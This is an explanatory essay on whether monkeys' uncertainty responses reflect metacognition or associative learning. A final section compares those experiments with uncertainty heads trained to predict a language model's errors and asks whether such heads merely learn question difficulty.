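They also thought it remarkable that a monkey kept working without immediate rewards, and doubted that rats or pigeons would. If they are right, researchers cannot easily use the method to find out which species monitor their uncertainty, because many animals would stop working.

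Their most useful point is that the dispute should be about the information an animal uses when it chooses. Reinforcement must help to explain why any animal chooses any response, so finding it in an experiment doesn't settle the dispute. A monkey might decline because of how a box looks, or because of some internal state that varies with its chance of being right.

### Does declining speed up reward?

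Smith, Couchman and Beran defended the earlier reply to Crystal and Foote that declining trials brings food sooner only if the animal already detects which ones are difficult. An example with invented values supports them. Suppose an animal gets 95 percent of easy trials and 50 percent of hard trials right, and half the trials are of each kind. Each trial takes 3 seconds, and each error adds a 20-second timeout.

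| What the animal does | Food per minute |
|---|---|
| Answers every trial | 5.1 |
| Declines the hard trials | 8.1 |
| Declines half the trials at random | 3.8 |
| Declines the easy trials | 1.9 |

Declining the hard trials brings almost 60 percent more food than answering everything, but declining at random brings less.

The critics can reply that the learner in the line example declines the right trials from the start by comparing three numbers and taking the largest, and that nothing in this process looks like a judgement of difficulty. Smith and colleagues might say that having two low numbers at once is the detection of difficulty. At this point the disagreement is about which processes should be called "associative", and no longer about what the animal does.

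Le Pelley defines learning as associative when an animal in some state X learns to make a response because of what followed that response. Smith, Couchman and Beran objected that this definition excludes nothing, since X could be a feeling of doubt. Smith's group had made the same complaint about the broad use of the word "stimulus".

The objection succeeds against the definition, because if associative learning can include learning to act on one's own doubt, showing that a monkey learned associatively does not show that it lacked metacognition. The objection only slightly weakens the model, however. Anyone building a simulation has to specify X, and if X is a stimulus, as in the registers that Smith, Zakrzewski and Church describe, the model is definite enough that it could be false. Jozefowiez and colleagues were willing to call every account of these tasks associative and argue only about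 X, which seems clearer.

### When two models make the same predictions

Jozefowiez and colleagues complained in 2009 that nobody had built a computable model of metacognition for these tasks. They argued that without one, proponents of metacognition were treating the failure of simple models as evidence for a mysterious faculty.

In 2015, Smith, Zakrzewski and Church built a metacognitive model that places two cut-offs on the range of impressions and declines any trial that falls between them. They compared it with an associative model, using about 3,000 trials from a macaque named Murph, who had done a Sparse-Dense task with 60 levels of density and feedback after every answer. The associative model missed his response rates by an average of 1.9 percentage points and the metacognitive model by 1.4. Each model had two adjustable settings.

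They then fitted the metacognitive model to the associative model's predictions, and the two differed by an average of only 0.13 points. They also made 17 versions of the metacognitive model, each with a wider range for declining than the last. The associative model could match every version, and its threshold for declining rose as the range widened. They concluded that the models are "exactly the same mathematical thing" and cannot show what kind of mind produced the data.

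This happens because the associative model declines a trial when the past error rate at that impression is too high, which for Murph meant above about 22 percent. Errors are most common near the boundary, so the model declines every trial whose impression falls between two cut-offs. The predictions are the same whether the cut-offs are called "confidence criteria" or the results of past timeouts.

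But the equivalence is narrower than that conclusion suggests, because all 17 versions had cut-offs at equal distances from the middle of the scale. A model with two free cut-offs can also place its declines off to one side, whereas a model that follows past errors must place them where the errors occurred. The 2006 monkey's displaced breakpoint therefore distinguishes these two models. It does not distinguish the metacognitive model from the learner that generalises from easy trials, because that learner can also shift its declines to one side.

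Models that fit the final pattern of responses equally well can still make different predictions about training. The learner in the line example should stop declining trials if it never makes errors on easy ones. The metacognitive model makes no prediction about this until someone adds an account of how the animal sets its two cut-offs.

Smith, Zakrzewski and Church also accused the modellers of a logical error, repeating the earlier objection that an associative model's good fit to an animal's behaviour cannot show that the behaviour is associative. They reported that editors and reviewers had recommended rejecting articles when such a model fitted the data.

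Those rejections would be hard to defend, but the accusation is only partly fair to Le Pelley. His simulation is a sound answer to the argument that no associative learner could produce a given result, because one learner that can is enough to disprove it, whether or not that learner resembles a monkey. The simulation alone cannot support the broader claim in his subtitle, "Simple Reinforcement Learning Explains Uncertainty in Nonhuman Animals".

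Both sides have claimed to offer the simpler explanation. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church argued that one capacity to monitor uncertainty could explain results from perception, memory and foraging, while critics kept proposing a new cue for each. Smith and colleagues added that people and monkeys produce nearly identical graphs in some of these tasks, so it is simpler to explain both in the same way. Jozefowiez and colleagues had already noticed that this similarity could also support the opposite conclusion. If a model without metacognition fits the monkeys' results, it may fit people's too, and psychologists may have been too quick to credit people with metacognition in these tasks.

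### How researchers now judge the associative account

Most researchers in the field now think that associative learning is not the whole explanation. In 2014, Smith and colleagues described the associative accounts as failed. Their reply to commentaries that year, *A tale of two comparative psychologies*, reported a "strong consensus" that one must look beyond associationism. They were not neutral judges, and Le Pelley continued to disagree. But in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers also endorsed their criticism of associative explanations, even though he doubts that the monkeys were thinking about their own minds.

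Later reviews reach similar but more cautious conclusions. Beran (2019), who helped run the deferred-feedback experiments, wrote that researchers still had to address important empirical and theoretical challenges before they could accept that some animals are metacognitive. In 2024, Subias and colleagues reported a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor and control some of their cognitive processes.

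Their review does not settle the argument with Le Pelley. It lists his paper among the early concerns that controls such as deferred feedback addressed. But the deferred-feedback experiments were published in 2006 and 2010, and he built his model to explain the 2010 experiment, so they cannot also be the answer to it.

Other experiments in the review are harder for models like his to explain. In the learner above, and in Crystal and Foote's explanation, the animal declines because both main answers are weak and the third response is stronger, which researchers call response competition. They can prevent it by asking the animal to judge its confidence after it has answered. In one such experiment, monkeys took a memory test and then chose between two icons. One guaranteed a small reward, and the other brought a larger gain if the answer had been right and a substantial loss if it had been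 wrong. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers. Since they had already answered, they could not have chosen it merely because the answers were weak.

A reinforcement learner could still learn when to bet, because the bets had consequences. Jozefowiez and colleagues thought their model could handle this kind of confidence task. They expected problems with the transfer of confidence judgements from perception to memory, because feedback about what a monkey sees does not obviously generalise to what it remembers. The case against simple reinforcement learning therefore rests more on that kind of transfer than on deferred feedback.

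Subias and colleagues recommend testing computational models across several tasks rather than fitting them to one task at a time. That would make it harder for either side to adjust a model to each new result. They also note that people sometimes use external cues to judge their own knowledge, so evidence that an animal does so would not by itself rule out metacognition. Researchers still disagree about whether the monitoring they find in apes and macaques counts as metacognition.

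## If feedback did not teach the response, what was the monkey responding to?

The monkey was probably responding to something that happened inside him as he tried to choose, not just to how the box looked. It may have been a feeling of uncertainty, although two weak urges to answer could have had a similar effect. There is no good evidence that he was thinking about his own mind.

Arguments about deferred feedback often confuse how the monkey learned the uncertainty response with what makes him use it on a particular trial. A child may learn to say "I'm tired" because her parents put her to bed when she says it at night and correct her when she says it to avoid her homework. That feedback taught her the phrase, but her own tiredness may prompt her to say it tonight. Food and timeouts could likewise teach a monkey to press "?" whenever he feels unsure. Conversely, a monkey could learn the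 response without any immediate feedback and use it for every box that looks middling.

Deferring feedback makes it unlikely that the monkey learned to decline certain boxes because they had been followed immediately by timeouts, but it does not show what prompts him to decline them now.

### Five possible signals

| Possible signal | Why the monkey presses "?" on a hard box |
|---|---|
| The stimulus | The box looks middling |
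| Response competition | His urges to press "S" and "D" are both weak, so a weak urge to press "?" wins |
| Hesitation | He detects that he is responding slowly or wavering |
| A feeling of uncertainty | Pressing either "S" or "D" feels like a bad idea |
| A representation of his own mind | He judges that he does not know which kind of box it is |

A box near the monkey's subjective breakpoint could produce all five of these at once, so the finding that the 2006 monkey's declines centred on his own breakpoint does not show which of the five he was using. Models like Le Pelley's require only the stimulus and a comparison between response values.

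Basile and Hampton (2014), in *Metacognition as discrimination*, suggested treating this question as an ordinary problem in psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. To find out whether a pigeon tells two lights apart by colour or by brightness, an experimenter can vary the colour while keeping the brightness the same. In principle, an experimenter can also vary one possible cause of declining a trial while holding the others constant. Basile and Hampton agreed with much of the criticism Smith's group made of associative models, but they doubted that the group's alternative would help specify how metacognition works.

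Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, divides the signals into public ones, which an outside observer could also detect, and private ones, which only the animal can. Public signals include the density of a box and a monkey's visible hesitation over the joystick. The strength of a memory is private. Hampton finds responses to private signals especially interesting because they look more like thinking about thinking.

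This approach lets researchers make progress without first agreeing on what counts as metacognition. It works less well for the last two signals in the table. An experimenter can change how a box looks without changing the payoffs, but it is much harder to make a monkey feel unsure while preventing him from judging that he is unsure.

### Could the monkey just be reporting a middling box?

The six capuchins described earlier are the first evidence against this. Beran, Smith and colleagues found in *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses* that the monkeys readily identified middling boxes for a food reward, but five of them hardly ever declined difficult boxes.

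Smith (2009) compared this result to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is that a dog did not bark. For capuchins at least, the result rules out the simplest stimulus account, in which seeing a middling box is enough to produce an uncertainty response. But only the "middle" response earned food, so the capuchins may have seen the same signal in both tasks and had good reason to act on it in only one.

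Smith, Coutinho and colleagues (2013), in *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, ran a more direct test with four macaques. The monkeys judged boxes as sparse or dense, and a third response served either to decline difficult trials or to identify boxes of middling density. Sometimes the monkeys also had to do a memory task while they judged the boxes. Psychologists add a second task like this, called a cognitive load, to find out which activities compete for the same mental resources. For example, a driver can usually chat on an empty road but stops talking at a difficult junction, which suggests that both activities need her attention.

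The memory task disrupted the uncertainty response ("?") far more than the "sparse", "middle" or "dense" responses. If "?" had only meant "this box is middling", the memory task should have disrupted it about as much as the "middle" response. So these macaques probably did not use the two responses in the same way.

The result is also hard to explain by response competition. The monkeys' "sparse" and "dense" responses held up fairly well under load, so the urges behind them were presumably still strong for easy boxes and weak for hard ones. A constant urge to press "?" should then have remained the strongest in the middle of the range. However, the load may have weakened the urge to decline. Declining could at best avoid a timeout, while correctly identifying a middling box could earn food, and a distracted monkey might drop the less rewarding response first. The experiment would be more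 convincing if the two responses had been equally rewarding.

Smith and colleagues concluded that declining is a higher-level decision that depends especially on attention and working memory, the short-term store for information in current use. They called this consistent with the possibility that the response is a basic behavioural sign of metacognition. Their caution is appropriate, because many difficult activities, such as mental arithmetic, depend on attention without being about one's own mind.

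### Could two weak urges explain it?

Asking an animal to bet either after it answers or before it sees the possible answers removes response competition.

Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans*, describe a task of this kind. A monkey saw a picture and later had to pick it out from three others. In some sessions he bet on his answer after giving it, and in others after seeing the picture but before seeing the four choices. A high bet won three tokens if he was right and lost three if he was wrong. A low bet always won one token. He got food once he had collected enough tokens.

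If *p* is his chance of being right, a high bet is worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 tokens on average. This is more than one token only when *p* is above two thirds. Guessing among four pictures gives him a 25 percent chance, so he does better by betting low unless he remembers the picture fairly well.

The monkeys made more high bets on the trials they got right. When they bet before the four pictures appeared, they could not have been reacting to competition between those pictures or to their own hesitation over them. They could still have been reacting to the picture they had just seen, since some pictures are easier to remember than others.

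Subias and colleagues describe another test of response competition, in which the food is made more attractive. An ape or monkey has to find food in one of several tubes and can bend down to look inside before choosing. Under the response competition account, an animal that doesn't know the food's location looks inside because it feels no strong urge to choose any one tube. Better food should strengthen the urge to choose and so reduce looking. Apes and macaques did not show this pattern. In one study, better food made apes look more often when they already knew where it was. This evidence against response competition is weaker than it seems, because an animal may simply enjoy looking at good food, and looking for information is a different response from declining a trial.

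Interfering with the brain is another way to separate confidence from choice. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports applying single magnetic pulses to part of the macaque prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The researchers found that this part supported metacognition independently of how well the monkeys did the task, and that the timing of the pulse mattered. If a monkey's confidence were only the strength of his winning answer, it should be hard to disturb one without disturbing the other.

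In the same experiment, the monkeys' metacognition was highly specific to either memory or perception. This is a problem for the idea that monkeys have one general sense of uncertainty, which Smith's group has favoured as the simplest explanation of results from many tasks. Hampton cites several studies in which monkeys transferred a metacognitive skill to a new domain, but says the transfer was sometimes weak. Perhaps monkeys have several signals of difficulty and can learn to give the same response to more than one.

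### What changing the stakes can show

In most of these experiments, the consequences of a correct answer and of an error stay the same from trial to trial. Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues objected in *Cashing out* that such fixed risks may encourage inflexible responses. They tested macaques and people on a task with changing stakes and interpreted the uncertainty response as a flexible decision in both species.

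An invented example shows why changing stakes are informative. Suppose each correct answer adds one pellet to a total the monkey has not yet received, an error loses the whole total, and pressing "?" delivers it. If he has *n* pellets at stake and considers only the next trial, answering yields *p*(*n* + 1) pellets on average, where *p* is his chance of being right, and pressing "?" yields *n*. He should answer only if *p* is above *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 50 percent with one pellet at stake, 80 percent with four and 90 percent with nine.

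If the monkey gets a certain density right 75 percent of the time, he should answer when one pellet is at stake and cash out when four are, even though the box is identical. A fixed habit of pressing "?" for boxes of that density would produce the same response in both cases, and so would competition between responses of fixed strength.

Flexible declining therefore counts against those explanations, but not against a learner that treats the amount at stake as part of the stimulus. With 26 densities and five levels of winnings, such a learner would have 130 combinations to learn about, which is not many for a macaque that does thousands of trials. The behavioural economic model could also produce flexible declining, since it already chooses the response with the highest expected payoff. A feeling of uncertainty is compatible with the result too, provided that the monkey weighs it against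 what he could lose, because knowing exactly how unsure he is would not be enough to decide whether to decline.

### The metacognitive illusion

People sometimes judge their own knowledge by misleading cues. In a 2008 experiment that Ferrigno and colleagues describe, people saw words in large or small print and said how likely they were to remember each one. They expected to remember the large words better, but did not. Psychologists call this a metacognitive illusion and often explain it by fluency, which is how easily the mind processes something. Large print is easy to read, and people seem to mistake that ease for a sign they will remember the word.

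Ferrigno's group looked for a similar illusion in macaques by changing the contrast of the pictures in the betting task. Half of the trials used black drawings on a white background, and half used light grey ones. Contrast did not affect the monkeys' accuracy, but they made more high bets when the contrast was high. The effect was small, and it remained when the experimenters controlled for accuracy.

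Contrast changed the monkeys' bets without changing their accuracy. That should not have happened if they had read their confidence directly from the memory that guided their answers, so the result counts against a signal that consists only of memory strength. It does not show that monkeys never have direct access to their memories. People wrongly expect to remember words better when they are in large print, yet they can still sometimes tell that they have forgotten a name.

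The result also makes it less likely that the monkeys relied only on their own hesitation. In a further analysis that controlled for response time, Ferrigno and colleagues measured other visual features and found that the monkeys bet high more often on complex pictures and on pictures unlike the rest of the set. Each one-unit increase in a feature multiplied the odds of a high bet by about 1.2 (coefficients of 0.15 to 0.20). When the monkeys bet after answering, their confidence was also lower if the wrong pictures resembled the right one.

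The contrast result is easier to interpret than the result for complex and unusual pictures, because those pictures were more memorable. Ferrigno and colleagues tried to remove this difference by analysing only correct trials, but a correct answer can come from a strong memory, a faint one or a lucky guess. More of the correct answers for complex pictures may have come from strong memories and fewer from guesses, in which case some of the monkeys' extra confidence was justified.

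Ferrigno and colleagues also took the illusion as strong evidence that the monkeys' judgements did not come only from associative learning. They argued that an associative learner should have maximised its rewards, whereas the monkeys earned less by following an uninformative cue. This confuses how the monkeys learned to bet with what they were responding to. A monkey may have learned from earlier rewards that high bets pay off for striking pictures, which was broadly true, and then extended this to high-contrast ones. An associative learner makes this kind of mistake when an experimenter changes the usual relation between a cue and success.

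It is unclear whether the monkeys bet high because the picture was vivid or because seeing it felt easy. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by making a picture easier to process without changing its appearance, perhaps by showing it briefly some time before the trial. If the monkey then bet higher on that picture without remembering it any better, its appearance could not explain the higher bet. He might be responding to familiarity, but that would at least be a private signal.

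### Feeling unsure without thinking about one's mind

Carruthers objects that Smith's group uses "metacognition" for two different things. One is executive control, in which some mental processes direct others, for instance by moving attention or keeping an image in working memory. The other is metarepresentation, having a thought about a thought, such as "I am not sure whether this box is dense". He argues that the monkey experiments are good evidence of executive control but not of metarepresentation.

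On his account, a monkey facing a hard box imagines pressing "D", which feels bad because, given what the monkey knows about the task, it seems unlikely to succeed. Imagining "S" feels bad too, so "?" looks like the best option. The monkey thinks only about boxes and actions, and never has to think about its own uncertainty.

Carruthers explains memory tests in a similar way. A monkey can follow the rule "take the test only if there was a triangle on the screen", with "triangle" standing for whatever image he remembers. If no image comes to mind, he declines the test. He has to search his memory, but he can do this without any idea what a memory is.

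This fits the results of the memory-load experiment, since imagining an action takes up working memory. Smith's group predicted the same result from uncertainty monitoring, so the experiment supports both views over a simple response to the look of the box, but does not favour one over the other.

In 2014 Carruthers proposed testing people who find it difficult to think about mental states, including some people with autism. If he is right, they should decline difficult trials as sensibly as anyone else but be worse at judging how unsure they are. He and four colleagues later tested a version of this in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams et al., 2020), which compared 25 children and adolescents with autism with 25 others of similar age and IQ. The participants judged which of two patches was a lighter blue or had more pixels, and then did one of two things.

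In the gambling task, modelled on the monkey experiments, participants chose between two shapes. One won 30 points after a correct answer and lost 30 after an error, and the other won or lost 10. In the confidence task, they answered "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?", with the same points at stake. The experimenters used a measure called meta-*d*′ to assess how well each response separated correct answers from errors. The group with autism averaged 0.88 in the confidence task, and the others averaged 1.36. In the gambling task, the averages were 0.91 and 1.03. After the experimenters adjusted for how well each person could tell the patches apart, only the difference in the confidence task was statistically significant.

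A second experiment used 160 university students. Half did one of the tasks by itself, and the other half did it while listening to short phrases and deciding what the speaker was thinking or feeling. For example, they heard an actor say "That is horrible" and had to choose between "disturbed" and "appalled". The listening task lowered the average score for confidence from 1.76 to 1.13, but the score for gambling only from 1.38 to 1.33. Another experiment used other secondary tasks to check that distraction in general was not the cause.

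People seem to use some of the same mental resources to judge their own confidence and to work out what others are thinking, but they can gamble sensibly without using those resources much. Monkeys may therefore be able to as well. Nicholson and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right, because people and monkeys may solve the same task in different ways.

The autism results are fairly fragile, and the experiment with students is stronger. In the autism study, the difference between the two tasks was barely significant (*p* = 0.05), and each person did only 60 trials per task.

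The payoffs in the gambling task are a bigger concern. Someone with a 60 percent chance of being right would win 6 points on average with the high-risk shape and 2 with the low-risk shape. The high-risk shape is better whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and even a guess between two patches reaches 50 percent. A person who cared only about points should therefore almost always have chosen the high-risk shape, however unsure she was. The low-risk choices probably came mostly from caution, which fits Carruthers's view that bad feelings guide these decisions. The macaques in Ferrigno's task had a reason to bet low, because a high bet was better only when their chance of being right was above two thirds. A gambling task that gave people the macaques' payoffs would be a better comparison.

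### Does a feeling of uncertainty count as metacognition?

Other philosophers are more willing than Carruthers to say that it does. Subias and colleagues distinguish declarative metacognition, which requires concepts of mental states, from procedural metacognition, which requires only feelings such as uncertainty or confidence. The philosopher Joëlle Proust has defended the idea of procedural metacognition. On her view, a monkey could monitor his own thinking through a feeling, without having the concept of a belief or a mind.

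Carruthers and Proust could agree that the monkey feels bad when he considers a hard box and disagree only about whether to call this metacognition. That disagreement is about words, but there is also a substantive question about what the feeling concerns. For Carruthers, the feeling makes pressing "D" seem bad, much as the smell of spoiled fruit makes eating it seem bad. On a procedural account, the feeling carries information about how the monkey's own judgement is going.

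Looking for missing information might seem to support the procedural account, because information remedies ignorance, not unpleasant actions in general. Carruthers and David Williams have answered that ignorance could make an animal curious, and curiosity could make it look, without the animal knowing that it is ignorant. They have also suggested that animals may decline trials because they appraise the risk of an action or feel anxious about it. These explanations are plausible, but in offering them Carruthers and Williams come close to conceding that the animal has an internal state that tracks what it does not know.

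The psychologist Josef Perner describes the remaining difficulty as the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey's uncertainty can make him press "?" without his knowing that he is uncertain. Subias and colleagues think that the illusion and the brain studies help here, because monkeys sometimes behaved as if they did not know something that they did know. This shows that a monkey's confidence does not always match his knowledge. But a monkey could respond to a signal of confidence, even a faulty one, without understanding that it is about him.

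None of these results shows that the monkeys were consciously aware of being unsure. A load on working memory can disrupt a decision, and a misleading picture can raise a bet, whether or not a conscious feeling is involved. Hampton notes that monkeys can sometimes report where an image appeared even when they fail to report that it appeared, which resembles blindsight in people with damage to the visual cortex. So an animal's behaviour can depend on information that it seems unable to report.

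Comparing the monkey with people is of limited help. A person who skips a hard trial often says she did so because she felt uncertain, but Carruthers doubts that the thought that she was uncertain caused her to skip. She may have had a bad feeling about both answers, pressed the third button, and then described the experience in terms of her own mind because people habitually think about themselves that way.

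## Do AI uncertainty heads have the same confound?

AI uncertainty heads have half of the confound. In the monkey experiments, researchers disagreed about how the animals had learned to decline hard trials and about what they were responding to when they declined one. Engineers train an uncertainty head on a record of right and wrong answers, so how it learned is known. It is still unclear what the head responds to, because it can score well just by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong.

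An uncertainty head is a small trained component attached to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. A program can then withhold the answer if that probability is low, much as a monkey declines a trial.

### How engineers train one

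Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a head called Gnosis for five language models. The models have 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the head has about 5 million.

They first had each model attempt about 14,000 competition maths problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once. They then gave each final answer a correctness label, 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 if it didn't. They discarded responses that contained no valid answer.

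For each remaining answer, the head received the hidden states from the model's last layer, a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment. It also received the model's attention maps, which record how heavily the model drew on each piece of text while processing another. It compressed both to a fixed size and turned them into a single number *p* between 0 and 1.

Training then adjusts the head to minimise a penalty called cross-entropy, averaged over all the answers. For an answer with label *y*, the penalty is

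loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the answer was right, the loss is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1. If the answer was wrong, the loss is −log(1 − *p*), which is small when *p* is near 0. A confident but wrong prediction therefore gives a very large loss. Training changes only the head's parameters. The language model stays frozen, so it gives the same answers as before and learns nothing from the labels. For the largest model, the whole process took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

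Labels can come from another model instead of an answer key. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) had models write texts such as biographies, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to split the texts into single claims and mark each as supported or unsupported. Words that belong to no claim, such as headings, do not count towards the loss. A head trained this way learns to predict GPT-4o's verdicts, including its mistakes. *Gaokerena* (2026), which describes a family of Persian medical models, builds on this method.

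### What the best head outputs

Take all the answers that give the head exactly the same features, and suppose that a share *q* of them are correct. The head must output the same *p* for all of them, so its average penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). It is negative when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and positive when *p* is above *q*, so the penalty is lowest at *p* = *q*. With *q* at 0.9 and natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.33 for an output of 0.9, 0.49 for 0.65 and 0.47 for an overconfident 0.99.

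The best possible output is therefore the probability of being correct given the features the head reads. *Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the general form of this result and notes that it also holds for squared error. A real head only approximates this probability because its data and capacity are limited.

The result holds for any features. Training pushes the head towards calibrated probabilities whether the features reflect how strongly the model recalls a fact or only that the question was about history.

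### A head that reads only the topic

Suppose a model answers 500 arithmetic questions and 500 questions about obscure dates. It gets 90 percent of the arithmetic and 40 percent of the dates right. A head that can detect only the topic will output 0.9 for every arithmetic answer and 0.4 for every date.

| | Right | Wrong | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 450 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Dates | 200 | 300 | 0.4 |

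This head is perfectly calibrated. For example, exactly 90 percent of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right.

It also separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

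The 650 right and 350 wrong answers form 650 × 350 = 227,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 135,000 of them, the right answer is arithmetic and the wrong one is a date, so the head ranks them correctly. In 10,000, the topics are reversed and the head ranks them incorrectly. The remaining 82,500 pairs are ties because both answers are on the same topic, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (135,000 + 41,250) / 227,500, or about 0.77.

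Within either topic, however, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The head gives a correctly recalled date the same score as a made-up one. Withholding every answer scored below 0.5 would raise the model's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent, but only by excluding all its answers about dates, including the 200 correct ones.

A head could score better without having found anything more interesting. Suppose the dates fall into two equal groups, and the model gets 70 percent right in one and 10 percent right in the other. A head that tells the groups apart reaches an AUROC of about 0.81. It might do so by detecting a sign in the activations that the model has retrieved a memory. But if the easier group happens to be dates after 1900, the head could reach the same score by detecting the century.

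Cross-entropy favours a head that uses more information, so training will not make a head ignore a sign of successful recall if it can detect one. But topic is usually easy to detect, and using it already reduces the penalty to 0.50, from 0.65 for a head that outputs 0.65 every time. A head with limited training data may learn to use little else.

### How this differs from the monkeys

The associative account of the monkeys was a hypothesis about their training, but we know that feedback shaped the head's scores because engineers trained it on correctness labels. There is no point in looking for evidence that the scores developed without feedback, since without those labels the head would output arbitrary numbers.

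This also means that the most striking evidence from the 2006 experiment could not count in a head's favour. The successful monkey declined Bin 6 and Bin 13 boxes equally often, though his accuracy was 0.95 for Bin 6 and 0.24 for Bin 13. A head trained on his answers, with density as its only feature, should output those accuracies. If it gave both bins the same score, an engineer would conclude that the training had failed.

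Gnosis also differs from the monkey experiment in that a separate component, the head, learns to judge the language model's answers. The monkey both judged the boxes and learned when to decline them. In this respect the head resembles the observers who rated the dolphin Natua's hesitation from the way he swam, except that its input is the model's internal activations. Good predictions from the head would show that the activations contain information about errors, but not that the language model uses it.

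As with the monkeys, however, we can't tell what a head's signal is now just from knowing that it learned from outcomes. The head might have learned from labels to detect something very like doubt.

### Do real heads rely on the question?

Researchers noticed this confound early. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". In a footnote, they acknowledged that a model might instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?" They partly addressed this by comparing two similarly capable models trained on different data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This is evidence that the predictions contain some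 information specific to the model, though not very much.

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well a classifier could predict from the question alone whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. They gave each question to a separate text model with only 22.7 million parameters, far smaller than LLaMA and too small to store many facts, and trained the classifier on that model's output. The classifier received nothing from inside LLaMA. They compared it with a second classifier that read LLaMA's hidden states before LLaMA answered.

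| Set of questions | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC from LLaMA's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Mintaka (short facts) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 |

On ParaRel, LLaMA got nearly everything right in some domains and nearly everything wrong in others, much as in the example with arithmetic and dates. An outsider who had seen only the question and LLaMA's past results could have matched most of the apparent self-knowledge there. With a 70-billion-parameter model, reading the hidden states added only about 0.03.

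Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two columns as an estimate of the model's self-awareness, but the estimate is rough. The small text model may miss features of a question that LLaMA's hidden states represent well, in which case part of the difference still comes from the question. A question can also look obscure for the same reason that LLaMA hasn't learned the answer, so the two sources of information overlap and subtraction can't cleanly separate them.

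*FactCheckmate* (2024) reports the opposite result. A head in that study predicted false statements from hidden states with more than 70 percent accuracy, while classifiers that received only the questions scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This suggests that the confound comes from particular sets of questions and does not affect every head. The classifiers' failure is weaker evidence than their success would have been, since a classifier can also fail because it represents the questions badly.

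The broadest form of the confound is not a serious problem for Gnosis. Of the questions it answered, the smallest model got about 48 percent of the maths and 38 percent of the trivia right. With equal numbers of each, a head that could only tell maths from trivia would have an AUROC of about 0.56. Ghasemabadi and Niu tested the two separately, and the head scored 0.95 on maths and 0.87 on trivia.

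Narrower differences between questions could still have helped Gnosis. The maths test combined three competitions of unequal difficulty, and a trivia question about a famous film is easier than one about a minor treaty. Gnosis also reads the finished answer, so it could use signs that any reader might notice, such as a confused argument. This is partly why Seo and colleagues chose to make predictions before the answer is generated.

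One result fits this worry quite well. Ghasemabadi and Niu used a head trained on the smallest model to judge answers from a model more than twice as large. Its AUROC on trivia was 0.86, compared with 0.89 for a head trained on the larger model itself. This could be because the same questions tend to be hard for related models, though Ghasemabadi and Niu take it to mean that errors leave similar traces in models of different sizes.

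The choice of features may matter too. Shelmanov and colleagues warn that hidden states carry a lot of information about the subject, which a head can overfit, and left hidden states out of their own design. Adding them made the head worse even on new biographies, the kind of text it had trained on. In Gnosis, by contrast, hidden states accounted for nearly all of the performance on trivia, reaching 0.87 alone, while attention maps reached 0.78. That could mean that hidden states show whether the model has recalled a fact, or only what the question is about.

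### Would deferring or shuffling the labels help?

Simply delaying the labels would not affect the head's training, because a computer stores each answer's activations with its label. Ghasemabadi and Niu's models had finished answering before the head's training began. A monkey, however, may forget a box before the feedback arrives. To imitate the monkey experiments, an engineer would have to break the pairing between activations and labels, for instance by shuffling the labels within blocks of four answers.

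Machine-learning researchers call this situation learning from label proportions. The learner receives examples in groups called bags, along with the share of each label in each bag, and must learn to predict the labels of single examples. *Learning from Aggregate responses* (2024) distinguishes bag-level methods from instance-level ones.

A common bag-level method averages the predictions over each bag and adjusts them until the average matches the known share of correct answers. If 10 of the 16 answers in a bag are right, the head's 16 outputs should average 0.625. One bag doesn't show which ten were right, but over many bags with different mixtures of questions, probabilities that are wrong for some kind of question will keep producing averages that differ from the known shares.

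An instance-level method gives each example its own substitute label. Busa-Fekete and colleagues first considered drawing that label at random according to the bag's proportions, so each answer in a bag with three right answers out of four has a 75% chance of being labeled 1. With random bags, this dilutes the signal just as block averages do. The same kind of correction undoes the dilution, but it adds noise that grows with the square of the bag size. If the label is the proportion itself, here 0.75, the noise grows only roughly linearly with the bag size.

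These methods can work well. Ma and colleagues trained an image classifier to sort photographs into ten categories using only the proportion of each category in randomly formed bags. Its accuracy was 94 percent with bags of 16, 84 percent with bags of 64 and 67 percent with bags of 128, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Their method also uses the totals to calculate how often pairs and larger sets of labels occur together in a bag. The correction from Busa-Fekete and colleagues reached only 33 percent with bags of 16 in these tests, partly because its corrected penalty can become negative, which can misdirect training. A good method would still have little trouble with blocks of four.

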